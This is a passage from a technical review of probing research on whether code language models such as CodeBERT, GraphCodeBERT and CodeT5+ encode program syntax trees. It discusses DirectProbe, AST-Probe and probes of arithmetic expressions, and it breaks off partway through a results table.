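Tree distance is the same in both directions, so reversing a pair changes x to −x but leaves its label unchanged. Any cluster that contains both x and −x has their midpoint, the origin, in its convex hull. The hulls of clusters with different labels cannot share a point, so if the sample contains a pair in both orders at each of the five distances, only one label can have a single cluster. The other four need at least two clusters each, for a total of at least nine. This minimum applies to any encoding of the tree, even a perfect one.

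The sampling rule allows such reversed pairs when the second token can be anything, because both tokens can then be keywords. The published counts fit this explanation closely. Anand and colleagues report 32 combinations of model and layer for this version of the task, and the smallest number of clusters is nine, which occurs ten times. In GraphCodeBERT's last layer, the pairs at distance 4 form one cluster and each of the other four distances forms two, as expected. The paper does not state whether the sample contained reversed pairs, so the explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

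In the identifier version, the first token is always a keyword and the second never is, so reversed pairs cannot occur. In this version, 16 of the 32 combinations have exactly five clusters for the five labels, including layer 5 of both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. These 16 count as linear encoding by Anand and colleagues' own criterion.

The sibling task has a similar problem, even though it joins vectors instead of subtracting them. In a function with two `if` statements, each `if` is a sibling of its own colon but not of the other statement's colon, which gives two sibling pairs and two non-sibling pairs. The joined vectors of the two sibling pairs have the same average as those of the two non-sibling pairs: the average `if` vector followed by the average colon vector. If all four pairs are in the sample, the hulls of the two labels share that point, and at least one label has to split.

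Five clusters for five labels would not be strong evidence of linear encoding either. In the distance task, two labels together have about 2,080 training pairs. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can usually separate up to about 1,540 randomly labeled points, so even a modest relationship between vectors and labels might be enough to separate 2,080. In every distance result in the paper's appendix, the smallest gap between clusters is also 0.0 at the reported precision.

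The number of clusters can also exaggerate small departures from linearity. When Zhou and Srikumar applied DirectProbe to part-of-speech tagging, vectors from the language model RoBERTa-large formed 1,487 clusters for 17 labels, but a linear classifier still fitted 99.97 per cent of the same training data. For these reasons, the counts are compatible with Wan and colleagues' structural probe but do not confirm it. A more direct test would be to fit the structural probe to the same token pairs and compare its errors.

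### What the accuracies add

The accuracies are also hard to interpret as a measure of encoded syntax, though they do not depend on whether one cluster per label is the right test of linearity. DirectProbe finds the nearest cluster using all the dimensions of the vectors, with no matrix B to pick out those that matter for syntax. Anand and colleagues also plotted the vectors in two dimensions and found that tokens grouped by type instead of by syntactic relation, which they saw as contradicting earlier probing results. However, the plots were based on raw distances, without B, so a structural probe could still succeed on the same vectors.

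Geometry may also explain part of the decline with distance. If the vectors follow the nested-shell pattern, the shells for 2 and 3 edges are 0.32 apart, while those for 5 and 6 edges are only 0.21 apart. With equal noise on every shell, larger distances would be harder to tell apart. Models may also encode distant relations less accurately, and these scores are not enough to separate the two causes.

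GraphCodeBERT's accuracy at distance 4 is 0.67 when the second token can be anything, but 0.52 when it is an identifier. Some of the success on mixed pairs therefore probably comes from keywords and punctuation, whose place in the tree is easier to guess. Wan and colleagues' correlation combines all token pairs, so it could hide the same weakness. Anand and colleagues found that attention weights largely missed the links between identifiers and the keywords and operators around them, although they captured links within each group better.

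Mixed pairs are not easier in every model. In its last layer, the 220-million-parameter model from CodeT5+, a family of code models that read and generate text, scored 0.65 on identifiers at distance 4 and 0.58 on mixed pairs. The two versions of the task used different functions and pairs, so small differences in score may not mean much.

### Middle layers, model size and fine-tuning

Anand and colleagues based their main results on last layers, whereas the structural probe had worked best at layer 5. Their appendix also gives results for middle layers. Averaging the accuracies for the five distances, with any second token, gives the following:

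| Model | Parameters | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| CodeT5+ | 220 million | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| CodeT5+ | 770 million | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| CodeT5+, encoder | 2 billion in total | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| CodeGen | 3.7 billion | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Results from the last layer understate what some models encode. The most extreme case is UniXcoder, another code model, whose average falls from 0.75 at layer 5 to 0.47 at layer 12. Last layers prepare the model's output, so they may discard structure that earlier layers used. Middle layers were also usually the best for syntactic tasks in Troshin and Chirkova's classifier experiments.

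The choice of layer matters for Anand and colleagues' claim that models with billions of parameters encode much less syntax than smaller ones. In the last layer, the 2-billion-parameter CodeT5+ model scores about 0.09 lower than the smaller versions. In the middle layers, the difference is at most 0.02. For identifier pairs in the middle layers, the 220-million and 2-billion versions both average 0.61, and the 770-million version averages 0.64.

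Differences in design also complicate the comparison. The 2-billion-parameter model combines a small encoder, which processes the input, with a much larger decoder, which produces the output. The encoder has the architecture of a 350-million-parameter model, so the row in the table doesn't really test the effect of 2 billion parameters. The decoder scored lower, at 0.51 in its middle layer and 0.47 in its last, but decoders usually have access only to the tokens to the left, so they may lack the context needed to determine the tree, whatever their size. Troshin and Chirkova found that decoder vectors performed about as well as or worse than encoder vectors on nearly all their tasks.

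Among models of the same design, size had little effect on performance in their syntactic tasks. They compared versions of CodeT5 with 60 and 220 million parameters and versions of PLBART with 140 and 400 million. The error in predicting a token's path from the root was between 1.1 and 1.4 per cent for all four. Larger models did better on some tasks involving variables, such as detecting undeclared ones. The evidence therefore does not establish that larger models encode syntax either better or worse.

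Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a specific task, has more varied effects. Anand and colleagues report that fine-tuned models encode syntax worse. Their appendix supports this for a version of CodeT5 trained to summarise code, which averages 0.62 in the last layer, compared with 0.71 for the original model. But CodeRL, which learned to generate code using feedback from test cases, shows almost no loss compared with the CodeT5 model it started from. Both average 0.64 in the last layer and 0.66 at layer 12.

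Troshin and Chirkova found a similar dependence on the task when they fine-tuned PLBART in five ways. Translating Python into Java preserved nearly all the information that their probes could extract. Generating code from English and summarising code usually caused slightly larger losses. Training PLBART to detect defects or duplicate code caused the largest losses, perhaps because these yes-or-no tasks can be solved using superficial clues and depend less on syntax than writing correct code does.

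### State space models and transformers

All the models above are transformers, which use attention to calculate how strongly each token should influence the others. A state space model instead combines tokens using learned filters, called kernels, whose weights depend on how far apart the tokens are. In *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, Wu, Verma and colleagues used DirectProbe to compare CodeSSM, a state space model, with RoCoder, a transformer. The models are similar in size and were trained on the same amount of data, so this comparison is better controlled than most of those between larger and smaller models.

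Before fine-tuning, CodeSSM was more accurate than RoCoder on the syntactic tasks. It performed best at layer 10 for tree distance and at layer 8 for siblings and data flow. RoCoder's accuracy dropped in its final layers, as it had for several of the transformers in the 2024 study. Both models had trained on sequences of at most 256 tokens, but Wu and colleagues also tested them on inputs of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, where CodeSSM's lead grew. They could test only CodeSSM on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens because RoCoder needed too much memory. In those tests, CodeSSM's accuracy on siblings, a local relation, fell in its deeper layers.

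The researchers then fine-tuned both models on two tasks. Training on matching questions with answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow reduced CodeSSM's accuracy only slightly. Training on type inference, which involves predicting the data type of each variable, had a much larger effect. CodeSSM lost accuracy, particularly on tokens close together in the tree, while RoCoder improved on such tokens. This matches the models' performance on the tasks themselves, where CodeSSM outperforms RoCoder at matching answers but does worse at type inference.

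Wu and colleagues traced the change to CodeSSM's kernels. After fine-tuning on type inference, kernels in the early layers concentrated more on nearby tokens, yet the model became worse at short tree distances. The researchers suggest that two kernels per layer were too few to handle both nearby and distant tokens. Adding a separate path for neighbouring tokens raised the type-inference score from 59.2 to 60.0, and using eight kernels raised it to 61.2. These gains support the explanation, but they do not show that losing tree distances caused the original weakness, since the changes could have helped in other ways.

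This study relies mainly on accuracy, so the problem with cluster counts does not affect its main comparison. The nearest-cluster rule could still favour one model. If token type accounts for less of the variation in CodeSSM's vectors than in the other model's, DirectProbe will detect tree distance more easily in them, even if a structural probe could recover it equally well from both models.

Other recent work on code uses different probes. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) trains a linear classifier at each layer to predict each token's syntax-tree node type, and *CoHalLo* works with adjacent tokens instead of all pairwise distances. Linear distance probes are still used outside program syntax. Vigneaux and colleagues applied them to English sentences, and *H-Probes* (2026) applies them to trees described in the prompt, in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Clustering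 and classifier experiments on program syntax cover models from 60 million to 3.7 billion parameters, but the direct evidence that a linear map recovers distances between code tokens still comes mainly from CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which have about 125 million parameters each.

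## Recovering a whole labelled syntax tree

Exact distances between leaves determine how a syntax tree branches but not the names of its constructs. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado criticised Wan and colleagues' tree metric for this reason, arguing that predicting the distance between two leaves does not show that a model encodes the whole AST. Their AST-Probe instead produces a complete labelled tree that researchers can compare with the parser's tree node by node.

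### Three lists that describe a tree

AST-Probe predicts three lists of values, and a fixed procedure then turns the lists into a tree. The encoding comes from *Straight to the Tree* (Shen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), which used it to parse English and Chinese sentences. The JavaScript statement `-x++;` makes a convenient example, because each of its constructs has exactly two children:

```
        expression statement
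            /          \
    unary expression    ;
       /       \
      -    update expression
               /    \
              x      ++
```

The first two lists have one entry for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The list d holds the pair's merge height, and c holds the label of the node where the two tokens meet:

- d = (2, 1, 3)
- c = (unary expression, update expression, expression statement)

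The lowest common ancestor of `x` and `++` is the update expression, which is one level above the leaves, so the middle entry of d is 1. The lowest common ancestor of `++` and `;` is the root, at height 3.

Neither list can record a construct that contains only one token, because their entries describe pairs of tokens. Python's `pass` is an example, since tree-sitter gives it its own statement node. The third list, u, covers such constructs with one entry per token, which is empty unless the token has a single-child node directly above it. Where several single-child nodes form a chain, Shen and colleagues' scheme joins their names into one label and later splits it.

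When a construct has more than two children, the conversion to a binary tree adds dummy nodes with empty labels. The argument list `(x, y)` has five children, counting the brackets and the comma. The conversion splits them off one at a time from the left, so the four pairs of neighbours have merge heights 4, 3, 2 and 1. Only the first pair is labelled "argument list", and the other three have empty labels. To undo the conversion, the decoder deletes every node with an empty label and attaches its children to its parent.

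This convention makes merge height quite different from nesting depth. A list of twenty numbers has 41 children, counting brackets and commas, so its top merge height is 40, while the three nested calls in `f(g(h(x)))` have a top merge height of only 9.

### Rebuilding the tree by hand

The decoder recovers the tree from d = (2, 1, 3) in three splits:

1. The largest value is 3, between `++` and `;`. The first split separates `- x ++` from `;`, and the node above them takes the third label, "expression statement".
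2. The part `- x ++` has the values 2 and 1. The larger is between `-` and `x`, so `-` splits off from `x ++` under a unary expression.
3. The part `x ++` has only the value 1. Splitting it gives the update expression.

The result is the original tree, and the values (20, 7, 90) would have given the same one.

If two values were swapped and the probe returned 1.4, 1.6 and 3.0, the second split would fall between `x` and `++`. The decoder would then group `-` with `x` first, as in `(-x)++`, which is not valid JavaScript. The labels stay attached to their pairs of neighbours, so the unary expression would cover `- x` and the update expression would cover `- x ++`. Both are wrong, and only the expression statement would still be correct.

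### What the probe learns

The probe starts, like Hewitt and Manning's, by multiplying each hidden representation hᵢ by a matrix B, which gives a shorter vector pᵢ = B·hᵢ. It then obtains all three lists from these shorter vectors:

- The predicted merge height of tokens i and i + 1 is the squared distance ‖pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ‖².
- The construct label depends on the difference pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ. The probe learns one vector for each possible label and chooses the label whose vector has the largest dot product with the difference.
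- The unary label comes from pᵢ alone, by the same kind of comparison with a second set of learned vectors.

The length of the difference therefore gives the height, and its direction gives the construct. B projects each hidden representation from 768 numbers to 128, so it has 98,304 entries, and each label adds another 128.

Training minimises the sum of four terms. The first is a ranking loss:

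Σ (over pairs i < j) max(0, 1 − sign(dᵢ − dⱼ) · (d̂ᵢ − d̂ⱼ))

where d holds the true merge heights and d̂ the predicted ones. A pair of entries adds nothing to the loss once the predictions are in the right order and at least 1 apart. Shen and colleagues introduced this loss because squared error punishes predictions that would produce the correct tree. For the JavaScript statement, the predictions 2.6, 0.9 and 6.0 have a squared error of 9.37 but a ranking loss of 0, and they rebuild the tree correctly. The faulty predictions 1.4, 1.6 and 3.0 have a squared error of only 0.72, but a ranking loss of 1.2.

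The ranking loss still imposes more constraints than are needed to recover the tree. In a function with two statements, the decoder never compares heights across the statements after splitting them apart, but the loss does. If the first statement contains a long flat list and the second some nested calls, the probe has to rank the list higher, although either order gives the same AST.

The second and third terms are standard classification losses for the construct labels and the unary labels. They fall as the probe gives the correct label a higher probability. The fourth is a penalty, 5·‖B·Bᵀ − I‖², where I is the identity matrix. It is zero when the rows of B have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so form an *orthonormal basis* of a subspace. Multiplying by B then selects certain directions of the model's vector space without stretching them.

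The constraint has a precedent in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020), whose probe rotates the vectors of BERT-large and then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. On English dependency distances, it did about as well as the ordinary structural probe, with a correlation of 0.842 against 0.843. It was slightly worse at memorising randomly generated trees, which is desirable in a probe. Its correlation with the random distances in its training data was 0.220, against 0.242 for the ordinary probe. AST-Probe keeps the perpendicular directions but has no weights, which affects how to interpret its results on subspace size.

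Shen and colleagues' parser predicts the same kind of lists but is much more complex, including two recurrent networks that read the whole sentence. It reached a labelled F1 of 91.8 out of 100 on the Penn Treebank. AST-Probe has no network of its own to combine information from distant tokens, so if a merge height depends on a bracket thirty tokens away, the language model's representations of the two neighbouring tokens must already contain that information.

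### Scores in Python, JavaScript and Go

Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado trained the probe on 20,000 CodeSearchNet snippets in each of three languages, using a 128-dimensional subspace. They tested five trained models and two baselines. One baseline used CodeBERT's embeddings, the vectors that enter its first layer. The other replaced the weights in CodeBERT's layers with random ones.

They scored the trees by their constituents. A predicted constituent counts as correct if the parser's tree has one with the same label over the same tokens. Precision is the share of predicted constituents that are correct, recall is the share of true constituents that the probe found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. By this measure the faulty tree for `-x++;` scores 0.33, because one of its three constituents is right. The main results for Python were:

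| Source of the vectors | Trained on | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | code and English descriptions | 0.755 |
| CodeBERT | code and English descriptions | 0.751 |
| RoBERTa | English text | 0.684 |
| Untrained baseline | random layers | 0.371 |
| CodeBERT embeddings alone | no layers applied | 0.357 |

In JavaScript and Go, the trained models again scored well above both baselines.

The method returns a whole tree for every snippet, but an F1 of 0.755 means that about a quarter of the constituents are wrong. If errors were independent, a snippet with ten constituents would be entirely correct about 6 per cent of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, since one misplaced split makes several constituents wrong, so the true share could be considerably higher, but it can't be calculated from F1 alone.

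The binary conversion may also account for some of the lost points. If the probe ranks the pair `x` and `,` above the pair `(` and `x` in `(x, y)`, the decoder splits after `x`, and the label "argument list" covers only `(` and `x`. The probe then misses the constituent, although the grammar doesn't specify whether `x` belongs more closely with the opening bracket or with the comma. A model could therefore encode the boundaries of the argument list perfectly and still lose points.

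The untrained baseline makes this a better-controlled experiment than Wan and colleagues' study. Random layers add only 0.014 to the embeddings' score, whereas one random layer more than doubled the share of correct edges in Hewitt and Manning's experiment. The difference probably arises because the two probes compare different pairs. ELMo's context-free vectors hold no position information, so a random layer that mixes neighbouring words helps a probe detect which words are close together, and close words are often linked. AST-Probe compares only neighbours, which are always the same distance apart, so this information is of little use. The preference for nearby words that Diego-Simón and colleagues found in the structural probe cannot inflate AST-Probe's score in the same way.

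Position can still help a little. The conversion always splits off the first child, so merge heights fall from left to right within a flat list, and a probe that predicted falling heights throughout would get some constituents right. Token identity is a stronger cue, because the construct label sits on the first pair of neighbours, which often includes an identifying token such as `(`, `if` or `*`. The embeddings' score of 0.357 roughly indicates how much a probe can recover from such cues when it sees only two tokens without context.

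Neither baseline is a parser built from simple rules. A short program that matches brackets and splits the text at commas and semicolons would recover many constituents without any learning. If it scored 0.70, a model score of 0.755 would be much less impressive than the comparison with 0.371 suggests. An untrained network is a poor substitute because matching brackets requires counting them in order, and random layers are unlikely to do that in a form the probe can use.

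### How much comes from training on code

RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as CodeBERT but was trained on English text, recovers Python trees with an F1 of 0.684. That is 0.313 above the untrained baseline, compared with 0.380 for CodeBERT. On this measure, training on English accounts for about four fifths of CodeBERT's gain, and training on code adds the remaining 0.067.

There are several possible explanations. Web text contains some code, so RoBERTa may have seen a fair amount of it. English also uses brackets, commas and quotation marks to group words, and a model that tracks them in prose can probably track them in Python. The probe is also trained on 20,000 labelled snippets, which are enough for it to learn how Python's constructs correspond to whatever grouping the model provides. RoBERTa's vectors may indicate only a strong boundary between two tokens, with the probe supplying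 the name of the construct.

Scoring the unlabelled tree and the labels separately would help to decide between these explanations, as would testing a language whose grouping symbols do not appear in English text. The current result supports the conclusion that trained language models hold information from which a linear probe can recover much of the AST, but it gives less support to the idea that they acquired this information by learning Python's grammar.

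### What distances between neighbours leave open

AST-Probe builds a more complete tree than the structural probe, but it is a weaker test of the model's geometry because it has to fit fewer distances. For a snippet of 100 tokens, it has to fit 99 distances, while the structural probe has to fit 4,950.

The decoder can rebuild the branching perfectly even when the distances between non-neighbouring tokens do not match the tree, as a small example shows (the example is original analysis). Suppose the probe projects the four tokens of `-x++;` to points on a line, at 0, 1.41, 0.41 and 2.15. The squared distances between neighbours are 2, 1 and 3, which are the true merge heights. But the squared distance between `-` and `++` is 0.17, although these tokens meet at height 2, and the squared distance between `x` and `;` is 0.54, although they meet at height 3.

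A high score is therefore consistent with two accounts of the model. In one, the distance between any two token vectors matches the distance between those tokens in the tree. In the other, each token carries a local signal about how major a boundary follows it, much as punctuation does in prose. The second would be enough to recover the AST, and is arguably a way of encoding it, but it would not give a later layer a direct measure of how closely two distant tokens are related. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by training B on neighbouring tokens and testing it on pairs further apart.

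*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (2022) does not use distances, partly because distance in the AST may not correspond to closeness in syntax. Its probe combines token vectors into a vector for each node of the tree, and a classifier predicts whether two nodes are close in the syntax. This gives non-terminals a representation, which the model lacks. However, the experimenter must first specify which tokens belong to each node, so the probe is given some of the structure that AST-Probe has to find. A second task, predicting the syntactic role of each token, needs no such information but does not yield a tree.

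### The size of the syntactic subspace

Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado also varied the number of dimensions in the projection. The probe performed best with 64 to 128, far fewer than the 768 in CodeBERT's vectors, and they inferred that the models use only a small part of their space for syntax. AST-Probe's accuracy declined when the projection had more dimensions than this, whereas Hewitt and Manning's accuracy for English had levelled off.

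The orthogonality constraint can cause such a decline by itself. When B is as large as the model's own space, 768 rows of length 1 that are all perpendicular amount to a rotation (with or without a reflection), which leaves every distance unchanged:

‖B·(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Training then has no effect on the predicted merge heights, which are the raw distances between the model's vectors. Those distances also reflect word meaning, position and everything else in the representation, so the predicted heights will be inaccurate at full size even if the model encodes syntax well.

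The same effect appears gradually at smaller sizes. In a vector of two numbers, the first might encode syntax and the second word meaning, and two neighbouring tokens might differ by 1 in the first and 5 in the second. A projection to one dimension can keep only the first number, which gives a squared distance of 1. A projection to two dimensions has to include both at full strength, which gives 26. Hewitt and Manning's unconstrained matrix could set the second number to zero, so extra dimensions would not have to add noise.

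Labels are different because the learned label vectors can give zero weight to any direction that does not help. At full size, they can implement any linear classifier on the original vectors. Adding dimensions should therefore make construct labels easier to fit and merge heights harder. The F1 score combines the two, so its peak is the best compromise under this particular constraint. A direction with weak but real syntactic information might fall outside the best 128 because it also carries too much unrelated information.

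Limisiewicz and Mareček's probe used very different numbers of dimensions depending on its settings. For English dependency distances, most of the 1,024 weights shrank to zero during training, leaving 189 dimensions. A small penalty on the remaining weights cut this to 76 and lowered the correlation only from 0.842 to 0.835. A stronger penalty left 21 dimensions and a correlation of 0.784. The number of dimensions also depended on what the probe predicted. For the depth of each word in the tree, 137 dimensions remained without the penalty. The strongest penalty left a single dimension, which still gave a correlation of 0.822.

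These results agree with the general claim that a linear probe needs only a small part of the space to recover syntax. They also suggest that any estimate of that part's size depends on the target, the constraint on B and how much accuracy the experimenter will give up.

### Which layers hold the tree

AST-Probe worked best on the middle layers, in line with the peak at layer 5 that Wan and colleagues found for leaf distances. The pattern is also common for natural language. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, examined 56 probing studies that report where syntax is easiest to detect and found that middle layers were the most prominent. According to the review, these studies usually describe syntax as more strongly encoded in the middle layers, but not confined to them.

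*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, December 2025) appears to contradict this. Its linear classifiers predicted the AST node type of each token in two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum around layer 9 of 32 in Llama and layer 36 of 64 in Qwen, then recovered towards the output.

One probe predicts a token's node type, which is often obvious from the token itself, as Karmakar and Robbes's results with English BERT suggested. The vector entering the first layer already identifies the token. Later layers mix in context, which may make the original token harder to identify, and a classifier that relies on it will then do worse. The other probe predicts merge height, which depends on two tokens and often on brackets or keywords far from both. Little of that information has been combined in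 the first layers, so this probe should peak later.

Other differences between the experiments could also contribute to the discrepancy. Several of the models that AST-Probe examined have around 125 million parameters or fewer, and encoders such as CodeBERT can use the tokens on both sides. Llama and Qwen have 8 and 32 billion parameters and process tokens only from left to right. At the first token of a long list, they have no access to the later items, although the merge height depends on how many there are. Fitting AST-Probe to Llama and Qwen and scoring d, c and u separately at every layer would show whether the targets alone explain the discrepancy. If the explanation above is right, u should peak in an early layer and d in a later one.

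Yin and colleagues interpret the dip as a stage at which the models represent what code does instead of how it is written. In support, they compared the average vectors of equivalent functions and found that renaming a function's variables, or solving the same problem in another programming language, changed the average least in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and 31 to 43 of Qwen. They call these "concept layers", and node-type accuracy is lowest within them in both models. The interpretation is plausible, but the models could still represent the tree's structure where node-type accuracy is low. Equivalent functions in Python and Java often have similarly nested loops and conditions, so a representation shared between languages could keep the grouping and lose only the language-specific names of the constructs.

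The same study also switched off small sets of neurons that were most influential for one programming language. Disabling 0.34 per cent of Llama's neurons, selected for Python, cut the share of Python problems it could solve within three attempts from 46.3 to 7.9 per cent. Disabling the same number at random cut that share to 37.8 per cent. Disabling the Python neurons also cut the JavaScript score from 40.9 to 9.2 per cent. These neurons affect code generation, but the researchers selected them by language and not by syntactic function, so the drop could come from losing Python's keywords, library names or grammar.

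### Probing models that receive the tree as input

DeepCodeProbe, by Majdinasab and colleagues, keeps AST-Probe's three-list format but redefines the lists as node numbers, child positions and node labels, without a binary conversion. It tests how much of a given structure a model retains, because the four small models in the study receive the structure as input. Three take ASTs, and the fourth, FuncGNN, takes control-flow graphs, which record the order in which a program's statements can run. The models in AST-Probe's experiments instead received code as text and had to infer its structure.

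| Model | Task | Positions (d, %) | Connections (c, %) | Labels (u, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST-NN, Java | detecting duplicate code | 8.3 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| SummarizationTF | summarising code | 13.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| CodeSumDRL | summarising code | 41.6 | 33.9 | 28.1 |
| FuncGNN | detecting duplicate code | 43.4 | 98.5 | 39.3 |

FuncGNN's 98.5 per cent refers to the connections in a graph that the model received as input, so it shows that the model retained this information well, not that it learned something about the language. For the other three, Majdinasab and colleagues concluded that the models cannot represent the full syntax and do not need to, since all of them perform well on their own tasks. A simpler probe, which predicted only whether each node has children, supports the second point. Its accuracy for AST-NN was 97.5 per cent in Java and 99.2 per cent in C.

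The low scores are harder to attribute to the models, because one extra statement can renumber most of a program's nodes, so a model could encode every local relation correctly and still score badly. The researchers contrast the scores with accuracies above 80 per cent in studies of larger models, but those studies used other targets. Accuracy also did not rise consistently with size. Doubling AST-NN's relevant layers from 128 to 256 units raised the accuracy for positions in C from 8.7 to 13.1 per cent, but doubling them again lowered it to 8.6. CodeSumDRL's accuracy rose from 41.6 to 50.4 per cent when it doubled from 512 to 1,024 units, but fell to 43.7 at 4,096.

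Majdinasab and colleagues checked that training had changed the vectors by comparing duplicate functions before and after training. In AST-NN's version for C, the average similarity between duplicates rose from 4.8 to 28.9 per cent, but similarity between unrelated functions also rose, from 1.9 to 20.4 per cent. This confirms that the model learned something about its input. Running the probe on the untrained networks would have been more informative, because it would have shown how much of each score comes from passing the tree through the model without any training.

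## Measuring nesting in arithmetic expressions

An untrained network can score higher on a syntax probe than a trained one. In *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) used a linear model to predict the syntax tree depth of arithmetic expressions such as `((6+2)-(3+7))`. The model predicted depth less accurately from a network trained to calculate the answer than from the same network with random weights. On code, by contrast, AST-Probe's untrained baseline scored far below the trained models.

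### Why researchers use arithmetic

An arithmetic language needs only numbers, a few operators and brackets. If every operation has its own pair of brackets, each expression has exactly one tree, and a network doesn't have to learn precedence rules. Regrouping a chain of subtractions usually changes its value, so a network that calculates new expressions correctly must respond to the grouping in some way.

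*The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando et al., 2026) also gives practical reasons: software can check exactly whether two expressions are equivalent, and freshly generated expressions are unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data.

The value of an arithmetic expression does not depend on every detail of its tree, since regrouping additions leaves it unchanged. If the language has only addition and subtraction, a network can get every answer right by working out whether to add or subtract each number. A number's sign flips once for every minus directly before it or before a bracket that encloses it. The network never has to calculate the value of a bracketed part or represent which of two additions comes first.

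### Which strategy a recurrent network follows

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, tested whether a network takes this shortcut. Their expressions use whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus, minus and brackets. They trained 20 gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one symbol at a time and update a single vector, here of only 15 numbers. The training data contained 3,000 expressions of each of five lengths (one, two, four, five and seven numbers), and the test expressions had up to nine numbers.

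The researchers compared two ways to evaluate an expression from left to right. The *recursive strategy* works out each bracketed part separately and stores the unfinished results outside it. The *cumulative strategy* keeps one running total, adds or subtracts each number immediately, and remembers only the signs it will need when brackets close. For `(5-((2-3)+7))`, the two strategies hold these values:

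| Number just read | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive strategy | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |
| Cumulative strategy | 5 | 3 | 6 | −1 |

When the last bracket closes, both give the answer, −1.

Hupkes and colleagues then trained linear *diagnostic classifiers* on the best GRU. These probes predict a hypothesised variable after every symbol. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predicted values correlated with the cumulative strategy's at 0.95 and with the recursive strategy's at 0.52. Another classifier predicted whether the cumulative strategy would add or subtract at each point. It was right at least 98 per cent of the time for expressions with up to five numbers and 93 per cent for those with nine.

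The 0.52 is weak evidence for even a partly recursive strategy, because the two strategies often hold the same value. They agree at every step on a fully left-branching expression such as `(((5-2)-3)+7)`. They differ on right-branching expressions such as `(5-(2-(3+7)))`, where the cumulative classifiers did poorly. Right-branching expressions should be easier under the cumulative strategy, which needs its stored signs for left-branching expressions but not for right-branching ones. The GRU also made much larger errors on right-branching expressions. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU only roughly approximates the cumulative strategy. They did not report results for the same classifiers on an untrained GRU.

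Right-branching expressions are still difficult for much larger models. In a study with 16 models and 2,450 expressions, Suau and colleagues had one language model turn an expression into a word problem and another recover the expression from the text. Accuracy was lower for right-branching trees than for left-branching trees of the same size.

The cumulative strategy complicates probing because a network can follow it without placing tokens at distances that match the tree. The network must track which minus signs apply to the current number, but after the last bracket it needs no information about nesting.

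### Predicting tree depth from a single vector

Chrupała and Alishahi probed exactly that final state. Their language has 14 symbols and this grammar:

```
E → L E O E R | D
O → + | -
L → (
R → )
D → 0 | 1 | ... | 9
```

They evaluated every operation modulo 10, which means keeping only the last digit of a non-negative result. In `((6+2)-(3+7))`, the left part gives 8 and the right part gives 0, so the value is 8.

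A short recursive program generated the expressions. With probability p, it writes a bracketed operation, chooses plus or minus at random, and calls itself to produce the two operands. Otherwise it writes a random digit. Each call divides p by a decay factor, so deeper levels are less likely to branch. For example, with a decay factor of 1.5, a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.6 one level down and 0.4 at the next. The researchers lowered the factor from 2.0 to 1.8 and then 1.5 during training, which made the expressions longer. Each network trained on about 22 million expressions in total.

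The networks were LSTMs, another kind of recurrent network, with 128 numbers in the hidden state. The state after the last symbol represented the whole expression. Chrupała and Alishahi trained this encoder on three separate tasks:

- calculating the expression's value;
- predicting the depth of its syntax tree;
- rewriting it with each operator before its operands, so that `((6+2)-(3+7))` becomes `(-(+62)(+37))`.

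The first task should require some sensitivity to grouping. The second can ignore the digits, and the third needs both the grouping and every symbol, but not the value. A linear regression then predicted value and tree depth from each encoder's final state. The scores are correlations between predicted and true values on held-out data:

| Encoder | Value | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.80 |
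| Trained to calculate the value | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Trained to predict depth | −0.03 | 1.00 |
| Trained to rewrite the expression | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The final state predicted depth better before any training (first row), so the 0.70 is not good evidence that the network learned about nesting by learning to calculate. The value column does not have this problem, because the untrained encoder scores almost zero there.

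The trained network may have tracked open brackets while reading and then discarded the information once only the answer mattered, so the lower score does not show that it never tracked nesting. Probing after every symbol, as Hupkes and colleagues did, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

### Comparing whole trees

Tree depth is a crude summary, since `(1+(2+3))` and `((1+2)+3)` have the same depth. Chrupała and Alishahi therefore also compared whole trees, using a *tree kernel*, which measures how many fragments two trees share. A fragment is a connected piece of a tree that includes either all of a node's children or none of them. If K(s, t) is the count for trees s and t, the normalised similarity is

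K(s, t) / √(K(s, s) · K(t, t))

It equals 1 when a tree is compared with itself. A further parameter, λ, gives larger fragments less weight when it is below 1.

The kernel depends on symbols as well as branching. With λ = 1, the count is 83 for `(1+2)` compared with itself, 46 for `(1+2)` and `(1-2)`, and 39 for `(1+2)` and `(3+4)`. All three expressions have the same branching, but the similarity to `(1+2)` is 0.55 for `(1-2)`, which has the same digits, and 0.47 for `(3+4)`, which shares only the operator.

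*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) measures how consistently expressions with similar trees also have similar vectors in the network. For every pair of expressions, it calculates the difference between their trees using the kernel, and the difference between their vectors using the angle between them. The score is the correlation between these two sets of differences.

Plain RSA uses the whole vector, so it can miss syntactic information that occupies only a small part of it. A variant called RSA-regress addresses this by choosing 200 reference expressions and describing every other expression by its similarity to each of them. A regression then predicts the 200 tree similarities from the 200 vector similarities. With λ = 0.5, the two methods gave these correlations:

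| Encoder | RSA | RSA-regress |
|---|---|---|
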